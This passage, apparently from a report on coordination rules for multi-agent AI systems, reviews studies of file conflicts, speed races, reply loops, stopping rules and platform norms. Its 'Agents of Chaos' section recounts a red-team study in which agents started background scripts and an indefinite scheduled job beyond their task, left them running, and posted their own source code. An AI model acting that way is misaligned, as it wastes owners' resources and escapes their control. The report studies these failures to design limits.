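Central planning isn't content-neutral, and it didn't remove every collision at Cursor. The company at first used an integrator, an agent that checked and combined all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused another bottleneck, since one small mistake could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor eventually accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final repair pass before release.

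Lin's account is useful because it describes failures in real work, but it comes from the company that built the system and doesn't include a controlled comparison. Cursor changed its models and prompts as well as its coordination rules, so the account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning. It also doesn't show that a well-designed lease would have failed.

Planning didn't end conflicts over files either. In July 2026, Cursor tested an older and a newer version of its system by having each rebuild the database program SQLite. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the older version got bogged down in conflicting changes, while every configuration of the newer one passed all the tests. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of the experiment, the most contested file had 7,771 conflicts in the older version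 and 47 in the newer one.

Some of these conflicts were disagreements about design. Cursor describes planners that had different ideas about the same files and kept reversing each other's changes. A lock would only have made them take turns reversing those changes. To fix this, Cursor had planners record their decisions in shared design documents, which a separate agent reconciles when they contradict each other.

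### When being first is worth money

A lock usually goes to whichever agent asks first. If being first is valuable, agents or their owners will spend money to become faster. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with this problem.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100 and sudden news makes it worth $101. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer while ten fast traders send orders to buy. Most exchanges process messages in order of arrival, so whoever's message arrives first, even if only by a millionth of a second, gets the $1 difference.

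In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied such races among traders of S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moved, the other lagged briefly, and a fast trader could profit from the gap. As traders got faster, the gap went from typically lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per gap hardly changed.

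They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then sets one price at which supply meets demand. In the example, the dealer usually has time to cancel the offer. If it remains, the ten traders have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $101. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand.

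Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade. Large companies' shares had about one race a minute, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading with dealers by 17%, but they did not measure batch auctions in use.

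Some financial exchanges use speed bumps, which are short delays on incoming orders. A delay that is the same for everyone doesn't change who comes first. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain orders without that delay, so those prices are current by the time a fast trader's order arrives.

Evidence on speed bumps is mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that exempted some of the orders dealers use to post prices. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, concluded that the change harmed the market as a whole. A Bank of Canada study, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

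### Buyers that take the first offer

Language-model buyers may favor faster sellers even when nobody intended speed to matter. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where assistant agents buy for customers and other agents sell for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. It is told to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

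The assistants chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the effect was smaller in at least one case. With contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% compared with 13.3%).

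The harm to customers depends on how much the offers differ. In a companion test of search results, the businesses were identical except for their place in the list. If the offers were also identical, an assistant lost nothing by accepting the first one, and the test of offers would show that sellers gain from speed but not that customers are harmed.

In another experiment, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from three to a hundred. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. They didn't isolate this cause, and a longer list can also confuse a model in other ways.

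These models are old, and newer ones may wait longer before paying. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how booking agents weigh price and quality, and it still treats the preference for first offers as something a model must overcome before its other preferences can be measured.

### Collecting offers for a fixed period

A marketplace could hold all offers for a fixed period and then deliver them to the buyer together, in random order. The rule would be content-neutral because it would need only the arrival times. In the search test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses shown together, which suggests that the bias toward first offers comes largely from offers arriving separately and that a collection period might reduce it. Random order would still be necessary to treat sellers fairly, because Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose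 the third restaurant 57.1% of the time. But the marketplace experiments didn't include a collection period, and comparing offers is a different task from choosing whom to contact.

The benefit depends on how many worthwhile offers arrive during the period. If prices for the same meal are spread evenly between $10 and $14, a buyer who takes the first offer pays $12 on average. The cheapest of three offers averages $11, and the cheapest of nine averages $10.40. Waiting for two more offers saves a dollar, but waiting for another six saves only 60 cents more. A short period that usually brings in three or four offers therefore gets most of the benefit.

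Collecting offers for a set period makes sense when differences in price or quality matter more to the buyer than speed, and when offers stay valid until the period ends. Someone with a burst pipe may prefer the first competent plumber. A hotel may sell its last room to another customer before the period ends, unless it agrees to reserve the room.

The same method can help when buyers compete for something scarce. If two hundred agents want ten concert tickets, a marketplace can collect requests for a minute and then draw lots, instead of selling to the agents with the fastest connections. But an owner with many accounts would have more chances to win.

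Sellers shouldn't be able to see each other's offers during the period, or each would have a reason to wait until the last moment and undercut the rest. Buyers' periods should end at different times so their assistants don't all try to pay at once.

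## Rules for replying and stopping

Turns and locks determine who acts next, but not when an exchange should end. Two agents can take turns correctly and still answer each other forever, because each message gives the other a reason to reply.

### How exchanges feed themselves

Suppose each message draws m replies on average. An opening message then draws m replies, those draw m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

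1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

With m = 0.5, an opening message and all the replies that follow from it total two messages on average. With m = 0.9 the average total is ten, and with m = 0.99 it is a hundred. If m is 1 or more, the expected total is unbounded.

The value of m can depend on group size. Suppose every message in a shared channel reaches all the other agents, and each of them answers one message in five. With five agents, m is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and an opening message produces a conversation of five messages on average, including the opening one. Adding a sixth agent raises m to 1, which makes the expected total unbounded even though each agent still answers one message in five.

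A hop limit bounds the total number of messages by limiting the length of each chain of replies. Every message has a number, each reply's number is one lower than that of the message it answers, and no agent may reply to a message numbered zero. If the opening message is numbered 5 and every message above zero gets two replies, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 messages.

A rate limit only slows the growth. If the channel accepts 60 messages a minute, the same exchange can exceed 63 messages in its second minute and reach 86,400 in 24 hours. A token bucket has the same weakness because it keeps refilling.

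But a hop limit doesn't restrict how many agents answer each message. If ten agents share a channel and each answers everything the others write, m is 9, and five further hops allow 66,430 messages. A busy channel therefore also needs a limit on replies per message. A limit of two would bring the maximum back to 63.

### Older norms for automatic correspondents

Automatic email replies caused this problem long before language models did. If two people on holiday both have automatic absence notices, one message between them can start an endless exchange. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard RFC 3834, sets out rules to prevent this.

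The main rule is that an automatic reply should carry a header field identifying it as automatic, and other automatic responders should not answer messages that have this field. If both programs comply, an automatic reply never triggers another, so m is zero after the first automatic reply.

Some programs omit the label or ignore it, so a second rule limits repetition. A program should not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, and Moore recommends seven days as the default. Suppose Anna writes to Ben just before she leaves, and both have programs that ignore the label. Ben's program sends Anna his notice, and Anna's program replies with hers. Ben's program has already answered Anna that week, so the exchange ends without either program having to recognise the other as a program.

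Moore also recommends sending an automatic reply to only one address, to reduce the risk of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", a fault in which one message triggers several others and each of those triggers several more. With a single recipient, an exchange may continue but is much less likely to multiply. Replies should go to the message's return address instead of the address in its Reply-To field, because a person may have put a mailing list in that field. The automatic reply can have an empty return address, so that there is no address to which an error report about it can be sent.

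These rules limit the damage, but Moore notes that an attacker can still direct automatic replies at a victim because anyone can easily forge an email address.

*Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), which specifies an early group chat system, distinguishes ordinary messages from notices. A program may reply automatically to an ordinary message but must never do so to a notice. This rule prevents loops between automatons, which the paper describes as clients controlled by "either an AI or other interactive program". An automaton that sends all its replies as notices can respond to anyone without starting a loop.

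The rule applies to servers too, which must not return an error. Someone who sends a notice to a misspelled name therefore never learns that it didn't arrive. progval (2021), in *ERR_NOSUCHNICK should not be sent as a reply to NOTICE*, reported a server that did return such errors, but acknowledged that the issue was somewhat controversial.

Neither rule can apply unchanged to language-model agents. An absence notice contains little that another program needs, so a program can ignore it without harm. But almost all messages between agents are automatic, and agents that ignored them all could not work together. Moore allowed for this by treating services that exist to answer requests differently from absence notices.

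A version for agents could require the sender to mark each message as a request or a notice, with answers counting as notices unless the sender chooses otherwise. The environment would refuse replies to notices, so an exchange would normally end once a question was answered. An agent that needed more information would have to send a new request. This rule would be content-neutral, since the environment would need to know only each message's type. The environment would still have to limit requests, because agents could mark every message as a request.

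### Two agents that talked for nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. In four of the attempts, they tried to start endless activity in two agents, Ash and Flux, which both ran on the language model Kimi K2.5.

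Two of the attempts ended by themselves. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it found one recent change, waited about three minutes and declared the files stable. In the other, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. After about six minutes, Flux worked out the mistake and ended the conversation.

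In a third request, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into the file it was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

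In the remaining attempt, which produced the long exchange, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which is under five tokens a minute. No ordinary rate limit would stop an exchange this slow. It was also cheap, since 60,000 tokens cost 90 cents at $15 per million, the highest price in HiveMind's list.

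The experiment is weak evidence that agents fall into loops on their own, because the instruction required a reply to every message, which sets m to 1, and the agents followed it. Flux went further by creating a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, so it could return to the conversation even if a message failed to prompt a reply.

OpenClaw's schedule can also restart an exchange. By default, it wakes each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so an idle agent has 48 chances a day to write to someone. In the study, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely used them to act on their own initiative.

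Agents may also be unable to stop when they try. In another test, a researcher reproached Ash for naming him in a public post and kept demanding larger concessions. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but answered whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mute function. Each incoming message started a new turn regardless of what Ash had announced. An environment could let an agent mute a channel for a set time and hold back messages during that period, so the agent would not have to decide again at every message to stop responding.

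### Unbounded loops in agents' code

Some loops come from the code around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for loops that can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. The scanner reported 74 potential cases in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
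|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a limit | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 |

All 68 loops lacked a firm bound, for overlapping reasons. In 28, tool results determined whether the program tried again, and in 26 the program relied on the model to end the loop.

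One planning program keeps asking a language model for a plan until it receives one it can read. It ignores reading errors, so a model that keeps producing malformed plans will keep getting the same request. An assistant published by NVIDIA also retries when a reply is empty, but it first adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation, so the conversation grows with each retry.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents run out of control. The scanner examined code without running it, so the loops it found could continue forever but may never have done so. It also missed at least seven unbounded loops, which Hou and colleagues found when they checked additional alerts from two other detection methods. The scanner was not designed to detect agents that keep working without making progress when the problem isn't visible in the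 code.

Popular software for building agents already includes limits on turns or repetitions, but a limit works only if it covers the whole loop. If a writing agent may take ten turns on a draft, and a reviewing agent can send the draft back for another ten any number of times, the total number of turns is unlimited. Conversely, all six of the scanner's false alarms involved an effective limit in a place where the scanner did not recognise it.

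Hou and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the model to stop eventually, and to limit turns or steps, retries and the size of the conversation history. Another reason not to rely on the model is that outside text, such as a web page or an email, can distort an agent's judgement of whether it has finished, so that it continues a completed task or abandons an incomplete one. An agent can still end a task early on its own judgement, but there should also be a limit that doesn't depend on that judgement.

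### When repetition is routine

Repeatedly undoing each other's work can be a misleading sign that agents are stuck in a loop, as research on Wikipedia's bots shows. These bots are scripts that carry out routine maintenance after being approved. On Wikipedia, an edit that undoes an earlier one is called a revert.

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues tracked how often Wikipedia bots reverted each other between 2001 and 2010. According to the 2016 preprint, the data covered every edit in 13 language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted mutual reverts as conflict and concluded that well-meaning bots could continue "sterile 'fights'" for years.

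Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and also sorted the reverts by purpose, using the short summaries that accompany edits. In articles on English Wikipedia, 49% of the reverts between bots maintained links to other language editions, and 45% fixed double redirects. They identified only 1.39% as fights, although they thought they had probably missed some. Across all languages, 3.5% of the reverts were fights, had no clear category or had the word "revert" in their summary.

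A redirect sends readers from an old title to the current one. Suppose "Big Apple" redirects to an article called "New York". An editor renames the article "New York City", and a bot updates the redirect. Later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot changes the redirect back. The second bot has reverted the first, but both edits were correct at the time. The GroupLens blog post *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* notes that several routine processes require bots to revert each other in this way.

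The disagreement continues to some extent. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) reports pairs of bots that reverted each other for years without anyone noticing, and attributes most reverts between bots to differing instructions. Both accounts can be partly right, because a rare conflict can still last for years. But Geiger and Halfaker have better evidence on how common conflict was, because they examined the purpose of the edits as well as their pattern.

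Repetition alone therefore doesn't show waste. A rule that blocked bots from undoing each other's edits would have stopped mostly useful maintenance on English Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker could separate maintenance from conflict only by using the edit summaries, which a content-neutral rule has to ignore. An operator could still count mutual reverts and, when the number is unusually high, alert a person instead of blocking the edits automatically.

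People watching agents directly can also mistake ordinary activity for a loop. Before the planned tests in *Agents of Chaos*, the owner of two agents saw them answering each other, panicked and shut down Flux. But a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more.

### Comparing stopping rules

An operator can cap the number of messages in an exchange, the length of its reply chains or its cost. The operator can also end the exchange when the agents stop making progress, or require a person to renew it. The table applies an example of each rule to the conversation between Ash and Flux, assuming they used tokens at a steady rate.

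| Rule | Example | Effect on the nine-day exchange | Useful work it may cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | 20 messages per conversation | Ends after 20 messages | A long negotiation or search for a bug |
| Hop count | Five further hops | Ends after six messages | A request that passes through many specialists |
| Token budget | 10,000 tokens | Ends after about a day and a half | A large task that is nearly complete |
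| No-progress test | Stop after ten messages that repeat earlier ones | Probably continues, because the conversation kept developing | Repeated checks on a slow process |
| Human renewal | Approval from the owner every 24 hours | Pauses after a day unless the owner renews it | Work that continues while the owner is away |

A turn cap is the easiest stopping rule to add, but it is hard to choose one number for different tasks. A cap of 20 turns is generous for booking a table but too low for finding a bug that takes 50. If the agent just stops at the cap, its work up to that point may be wasted. It helps to warn the agent one turn earlier so it can save its results or hand over the task. The cap should also apply to the whole task, because otherwise two agents can reset the count by starting a new conversation.

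Hop counts suit agents with different owners because each message carries its own count, so no one needs to keep a central record. The environment should set the count, or an agent could raise it. The count restarts when an agent sends a new message instead of a reply. A scheduled job like the one Flux created could start a new chain every time it ran, so scheduled messages need a separate limit.

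A token budget catches exchanges that are too slow to trigger a rate limit, but it counts only the tokens the language model uses. The two scripts that Ash left running were ordinary programs, which can run indefinitely without using any tokens. An expiry date would stop them. The environment could give every background job one by default and require the agent to renew it to keep the job running.

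### Testing for progress

A no-progress test comes closest to measuring what the operator cares about. One version computes a fingerprint of the shared files, a short code that changes whenever the files do, after every round. If the fingerprint stays the same for ten rounds, the exchange stops. The operator can compare fingerprints without reading the files, although this requires slightly more information than a log of who acted and when.

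The test can miss a loop because activity can look like progress. In the monitoring task, every check would write a new time into the file and change the fingerprint, so the test would never stop the loop. A developer could exclude timestamps, but would have to know in advance which changes don't matter.

It can also miss agents that undo each other's work. Cursor's planners kept reversing each other's changes, so the files differed after each round even though the project wasn't advancing. Comparing each fingerprint with all earlier ones would catch this, because the files would return to a previous state. But a correct edit can also restore a previous state, as when a Wikipedia bot changes a redirect back after an article regains its old name.

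An agent that makes no visible progress may be waiting for something. If it checks every minute whether an hour-long test has finished, it makes 60 checks without visible progress, and a rule that stops stalled agents could stop it by mistake. The operator can prevent this by letting agents register what they are waiting for and waking them when it happens, which also saves the compute used by the checks.

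### The exchange that became a project

The conversation between Ash and Flux is a hard case for message caps. The agents began with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and wrote reusable instructions for applying it. A cap of 20 messages might have ended the conversation before they produced either.

Shapira and colleagues nevertheless treat the exchange as a waste of resources. The researcher who started it did not own the agents, and nobody had asked for a protocol. Another owner might have been pleased with the same result. Whether the work was worthwhile depended on what the owner wanted, so it can't be determined even from a complete transcript.

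Human renewal leaves the decision to continue an exchange to the person who can make it. The environment only checks whether the owner has renewed, so the rule stays content-neutral even if the owner reads every message before deciding. Approval should come from the owner who pays for the agents, because anyone trying to waste the owner's resources would also renew the exchange. Pausing the conversation is better than deleting it, because an owner who returns after a weekend can resume useful work.

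Reviewing exchanges takes the owner's attention, and an owner with many to review would probably approve most of them unread. For a single cheap exchange, even a weekly review may not be worthwhile. The conversation between Ash and Flux averaged about 47,000 tokens a week, which would cost about 70 cents at $15 per million tokens. A few minutes of most people's time is worth more than that.

It therefore makes more sense to base renewal on spending than on elapsed time. An exchange could continue until it had used, say, $10, and then pause for approval. At 70 cents a week, Ash and Flux could have talked for about 14 weeks before needing approval.

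Tracking spending alone would miss actions that cost little but have lasting effects. Flux posted its source code during a six-minute conversation and set up a permanent job during the longer one. An operator could also require the owner's approval whenever an agent tries to create a job with no end date. This check would rely only on the type of action, and it would have alerted the owner to the long exchange when Flux went to create its job. It would not have stopped Flux from posting its code, because that looks like any other message in a log without text.

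## Written norms and enforced limits

Enforcing a stopping rule or any other limit takes effort and the power to refuse actions, so it helps to know which written rules agents will follow without enforcement. That depends largely on who loses when an agent breaks the rule.

### Conventions and restraint

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, meet in a narrow aisle. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they collide. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

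| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A keeps left | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Once the robots expect each other to keep right, a robot that keeps left crashes and ends up 11 points worse off, so nobody has to punish it. The robots only need to know which side the others use, and they can learn that from a written norm.

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a service that gets slower the more they use it. Each request is worth 120 cents, minus one cent for every request the two agents send that minute. Each agent can send 30 or 40 requests a minute, and the table shows what each earns per minute.

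| | B sends 30 | B sends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A sends 30 | $18, $18 | $15, $20 |
| A sends 40 | $20, $15 | $16, $16 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by sending 40 requests. It gets $20 instead of $18 if B sends 30, and $16 instead of $15 if B sends 40. The same is true for B, so both send 40 and earn $16, although they would each earn $18 if both sent 30. A written norm of 30 doesn't change these payoffs. This is why Reid and colleagues warn that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource.

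A norm of restraint can sustain itself if the same agents keep meeting. Suppose each agent responds to a breach by sending 40 requests in every later minute. An agent that breaks the norm gains $2 once and loses $2 in each minute that follows, so restraint pays if the chance of continuing for another minute is always at least one half. But this only works if agents can see how much the others use. The threat also works poorly in a large group, because the extra requests slow down everyone who kept the norm.

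A fine can also change the incentives. If breaking the norm costs an agent more than $2 on average, each agent does best by sending 30 requests, so an operator who checks only one minute in ten has to set the fine above $20. A limit that blocks the 31st request also holds agents to 30, and the operator doesn't need to know how much an agent would gain by sending more.

These tables show what agents have reason to do, which may differ from what they do. A language model may follow an instruction to send 30 requests even if its principal would earn more from 40. But a principal who notices the difference can rewrite the instruction, so a norm of restraint can weaken even when agents follow their instructions.

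### Laws designed in advance

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied rules that a designer sets before the agents start work. One of their examples was a Stanford project that planned to put about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by different people, in a building. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that negotiated whenever their paths crossed might have to negotiate at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

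They call such a rule a social law. Formally, it is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action whenever a given condition holds. For example, a constraint might forbid a robot from driving on the left when it is in an aisle. The designer also lists the focal states, the situations that agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to take it from the first to the second, as long as the other agents also obey the law.

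A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. If robots are allowed to drive anywhere, they could crash into each other. Banning all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot could reach its destination.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out several traffic laws for robots on a square grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Under the simplest, all robots move constantly along one winding route that passes through every position and returns to the start. They never collide, even if they have no sensors. But on a grid of 100 by 100 positions, a robot has to take 9,999 steps to reach the position just behind it.

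A better law requires robots to detect others in neighbouring positions. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes how to move within the blocks between the streets. Each robot still plans its own trips. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip the length of one side takes about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone. For long trips, the law barely increases energy use, because a waiting robot can switch itself off.

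Several social laws may be useful in the same environment. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible while still letting them reach their goals. An agent whose goals or abilities change then has more ways to adapt without disturbing the others.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. The problem is hard because banning one action can determine whether another works. In their proof, actions come in opposing pairs, and an action has the desired effect only if the law forbids its opposite. An agent has to get through a series of steps, and a ban that makes one step possible may block another. With 30 pairs, there are over a billion ways to choose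 one action from each pair to forbid.

This is less of a problem because a designer has to find the law only once, before the agents start. The search is fast when an agent's state divides into parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. People can often find a good law, such as keeping to the right, without any search.

### When obedience is rational

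Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the laws, and left open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do. Their assumption is reasonable when one designer builds all the agents. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) considers agents built by different designers, where it may be irrational for an agent to obey some laws. It calls a law stable if no agent can guarantee itself a better result by breaking the law while the others obey it.

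He also distinguished a convention, which prescribes exactly one action for each agent, from a law that leaves several actions open. Leaving a choice open can make obedience more attractive. Suppose an operator can check an agent's usage log in only one of two hours. The agent gets 1 point for keeping to its usage limit, 2 for exceeding it in the unchecked hour and 0 for exceeding it in the checked hour. If the rules require the operator to check the first hour, the agent gains by exceeding the limit in the second, but if they let the operator check either hour, only obedience guarantees the agent 1 point.

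Tennenholtz proved that stable laws exist in some situations where no stable convention does, although in others neither exists. The result applies to agents that judge each option by its worst outcome. In the example, an agent that judges options by their average outcome and thinks both hours equally likely would expect 1 point either way, so the operator would need a larger penalty to deter it.

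### Six rule changes on Moltbook

Moltbook offers a rare chance to see how thousands of language-model agents with different owners react to new rules. Agents that join through OpenClaw regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it. A second file describes what agents can do on the platform, and a third, added in February 2026, contains rules.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and found six changes during their 40 days of data, which cover 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, although they had only four days of data after the last one.

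| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No figure given | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | 90.1% of posts received a comment | 32.0% |
| 8 February | In its first 24 hours, an agent may write three posts and twenty comments and create one community | 32.91 actions on a newcomer's first day | 3.96 |
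| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts a day there | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle check for new posts, and looser rules on following other agents | 12,176 posts a day, 8.3% of them spam | 31,629 posts a day, 15.6% of them spam |
| About 1 March | Rewritten checklist | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. Their hard constraints include the caps on newcomers and the ban on cryptocurrency promotion. First-day actions fell 88% after the caps, and posts promoting cryptocurrency fell 83% after the ban. Their examples of soft guidance include advice to upvote helpful posts and welcome newcomers, which agents ignored while it appeared only in a reference file.

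The study has no control group because every agent on the platform received the same files. The changes also came so close together that each of the first five comparisons includes at least one other change. For example, the week after the new check-in interval includes the caps on newcomers, and the week after the puzzle check includes the rewritten checklist.

### A flood of token posts

Cryptocurrency posts were also changing Moltbook in February. Many of the site's posts are short pieces of code that create or claim tokens, and nobody expects a reply to them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of other posts. Token posts peaked on 9 February, when they made up 96% of the day's 371,221 posts.

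The peak came four days after agents began checking in every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall in commented posts to the more active agents producing posts faster than others could comment on them. But much of the fall may reflect a change in what agents posted. If 55% of posts were token posts, the two commenting rates above would give an overall rate of 32%, which is what the study found after the change. Token posts can't explain the whole fall, because the 90.1% rate before the change is well above the average for ordinary posts.

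The flood also makes it hard to judge how the caps affected newcomers. Their average number of posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. If their remaining actions were comments, the average number of comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the cap of twenty. A cap could cause a drop this large if a few very active newcomers had written most of the earlier comments.

But commenting collapsed across the whole platform at the same time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily comments peaked at 2.2 million between 4 and 6 February and were below 10,000 on 11 and 12 February. A cap on newcomers can't explain why established agents also commented less. The newcomers may also have differed from those who joined earlier. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February, the day after the caps appeared, and agents that join to claim tokens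 have little reason to comment.

A better test would compare newcomers with agents that had joined a few days earlier and were already exempt from the caps. If both groups' comments fell by the same proportion, the caps would probably have had little effect.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion appears to have had much less effect after accounting for the general fall in posting. In the general forum, the share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These percentages and the daily counts imply that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, almost as much as the 83% fall in cryptocurrency posts.

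The ban may have taken longer to work, because the share was down to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. But the share rose to 53.1% the next week, while the ban was still in place. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents promoting cryptocurrency got around the puzzle check or took advantage of the looser rules on following.

### Which limits Moltbook enforced

Some of the study's hard constraints are written norms rather than enforced limits. The change to the general forum was an instruction telling agents what not to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in posts in March to another instruction, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". They call this the largest single fall in the data, so by their account a written norm produced one of the strongest effects.

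Even the numerical limits may not have been enforced. Newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, although the cap was three. The study's first day may not match the 24 hours in the rule, for instance if an agent registered long before it first posted. But the figures provide no evidence that the cap restrained anyone.

The comment limit of 31 January also seems to have had little effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues say its effect was lost in the later influx of agents. But they also found one agent with 58,995 posts and comments, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, which uses a larger collection, reports no agent with more than 10,235 posts, so at least 48,000 of this agent's actions were probably comments. The limit would have allowed about 3,800 comments from 31 January to the end of the study. Unless the agent wrote nearly all its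 comments in the four days before the limit began, Moltbook did not enforce it.

The puzzle check is the clearest case of enforcement, since a new post stays hidden until its author solves a maths puzzle. The total number of posts rose by 160%, but the number that passed the check rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. The share that passed fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share waiting for an answer rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless count the check as a failure because posts and spam increased.

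If the waiting posts stayed hidden, the check kept most of the extra posts out of view. The study doesn't show how much of the spam was among them. The check's start date is also unclear, because some posts from before 25 February already had a failed or pending status. Moltbook may have used a version of the check before one appeared in its files.

### Text that agents act on

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer a second distinction, between text that an agent carries out as a step in its checklist and text that is merely available to it. This fits their evidence better than a division into hard and soft rules. It would explain why a sentence in the checklist could reduce posting while advice in a reference file had no effect. Operators may therefore be able to make an important norm more effective by moving it into the checklist, without building any means of enforcement.

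The rewritten checklist tested this idea, with mixed results. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the original author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also included a step to upvote everything the agent enjoyed, which is the main example of guidance that began to work once it entered the checklist. Even so, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

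Four days may have been too short for these habits to change. The short period also weakens the evidence for the fall in posting. Moltbook introduced the new checklist around 1 March, but the comparison divides the data at 5 March, the date of the first archived copy, so some days under the new checklist may count as "before". The starting point was also unusually high because of the surge after 25 February. At 17,616 posts a day, agents were still posting 45% more than in the week before that surge, so part of the fall may be the surge ending.

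A controlled experiment gives better evidence that text can restrain agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. All worked through the same checklist about 400 times. Five of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same settings except for a file describing their personality. One agent's file told it to speak rarely, and it averaged 9.3 words per post or comment. The agent with the default file averaged 92, and the one designed to explain things at length averaged 261.

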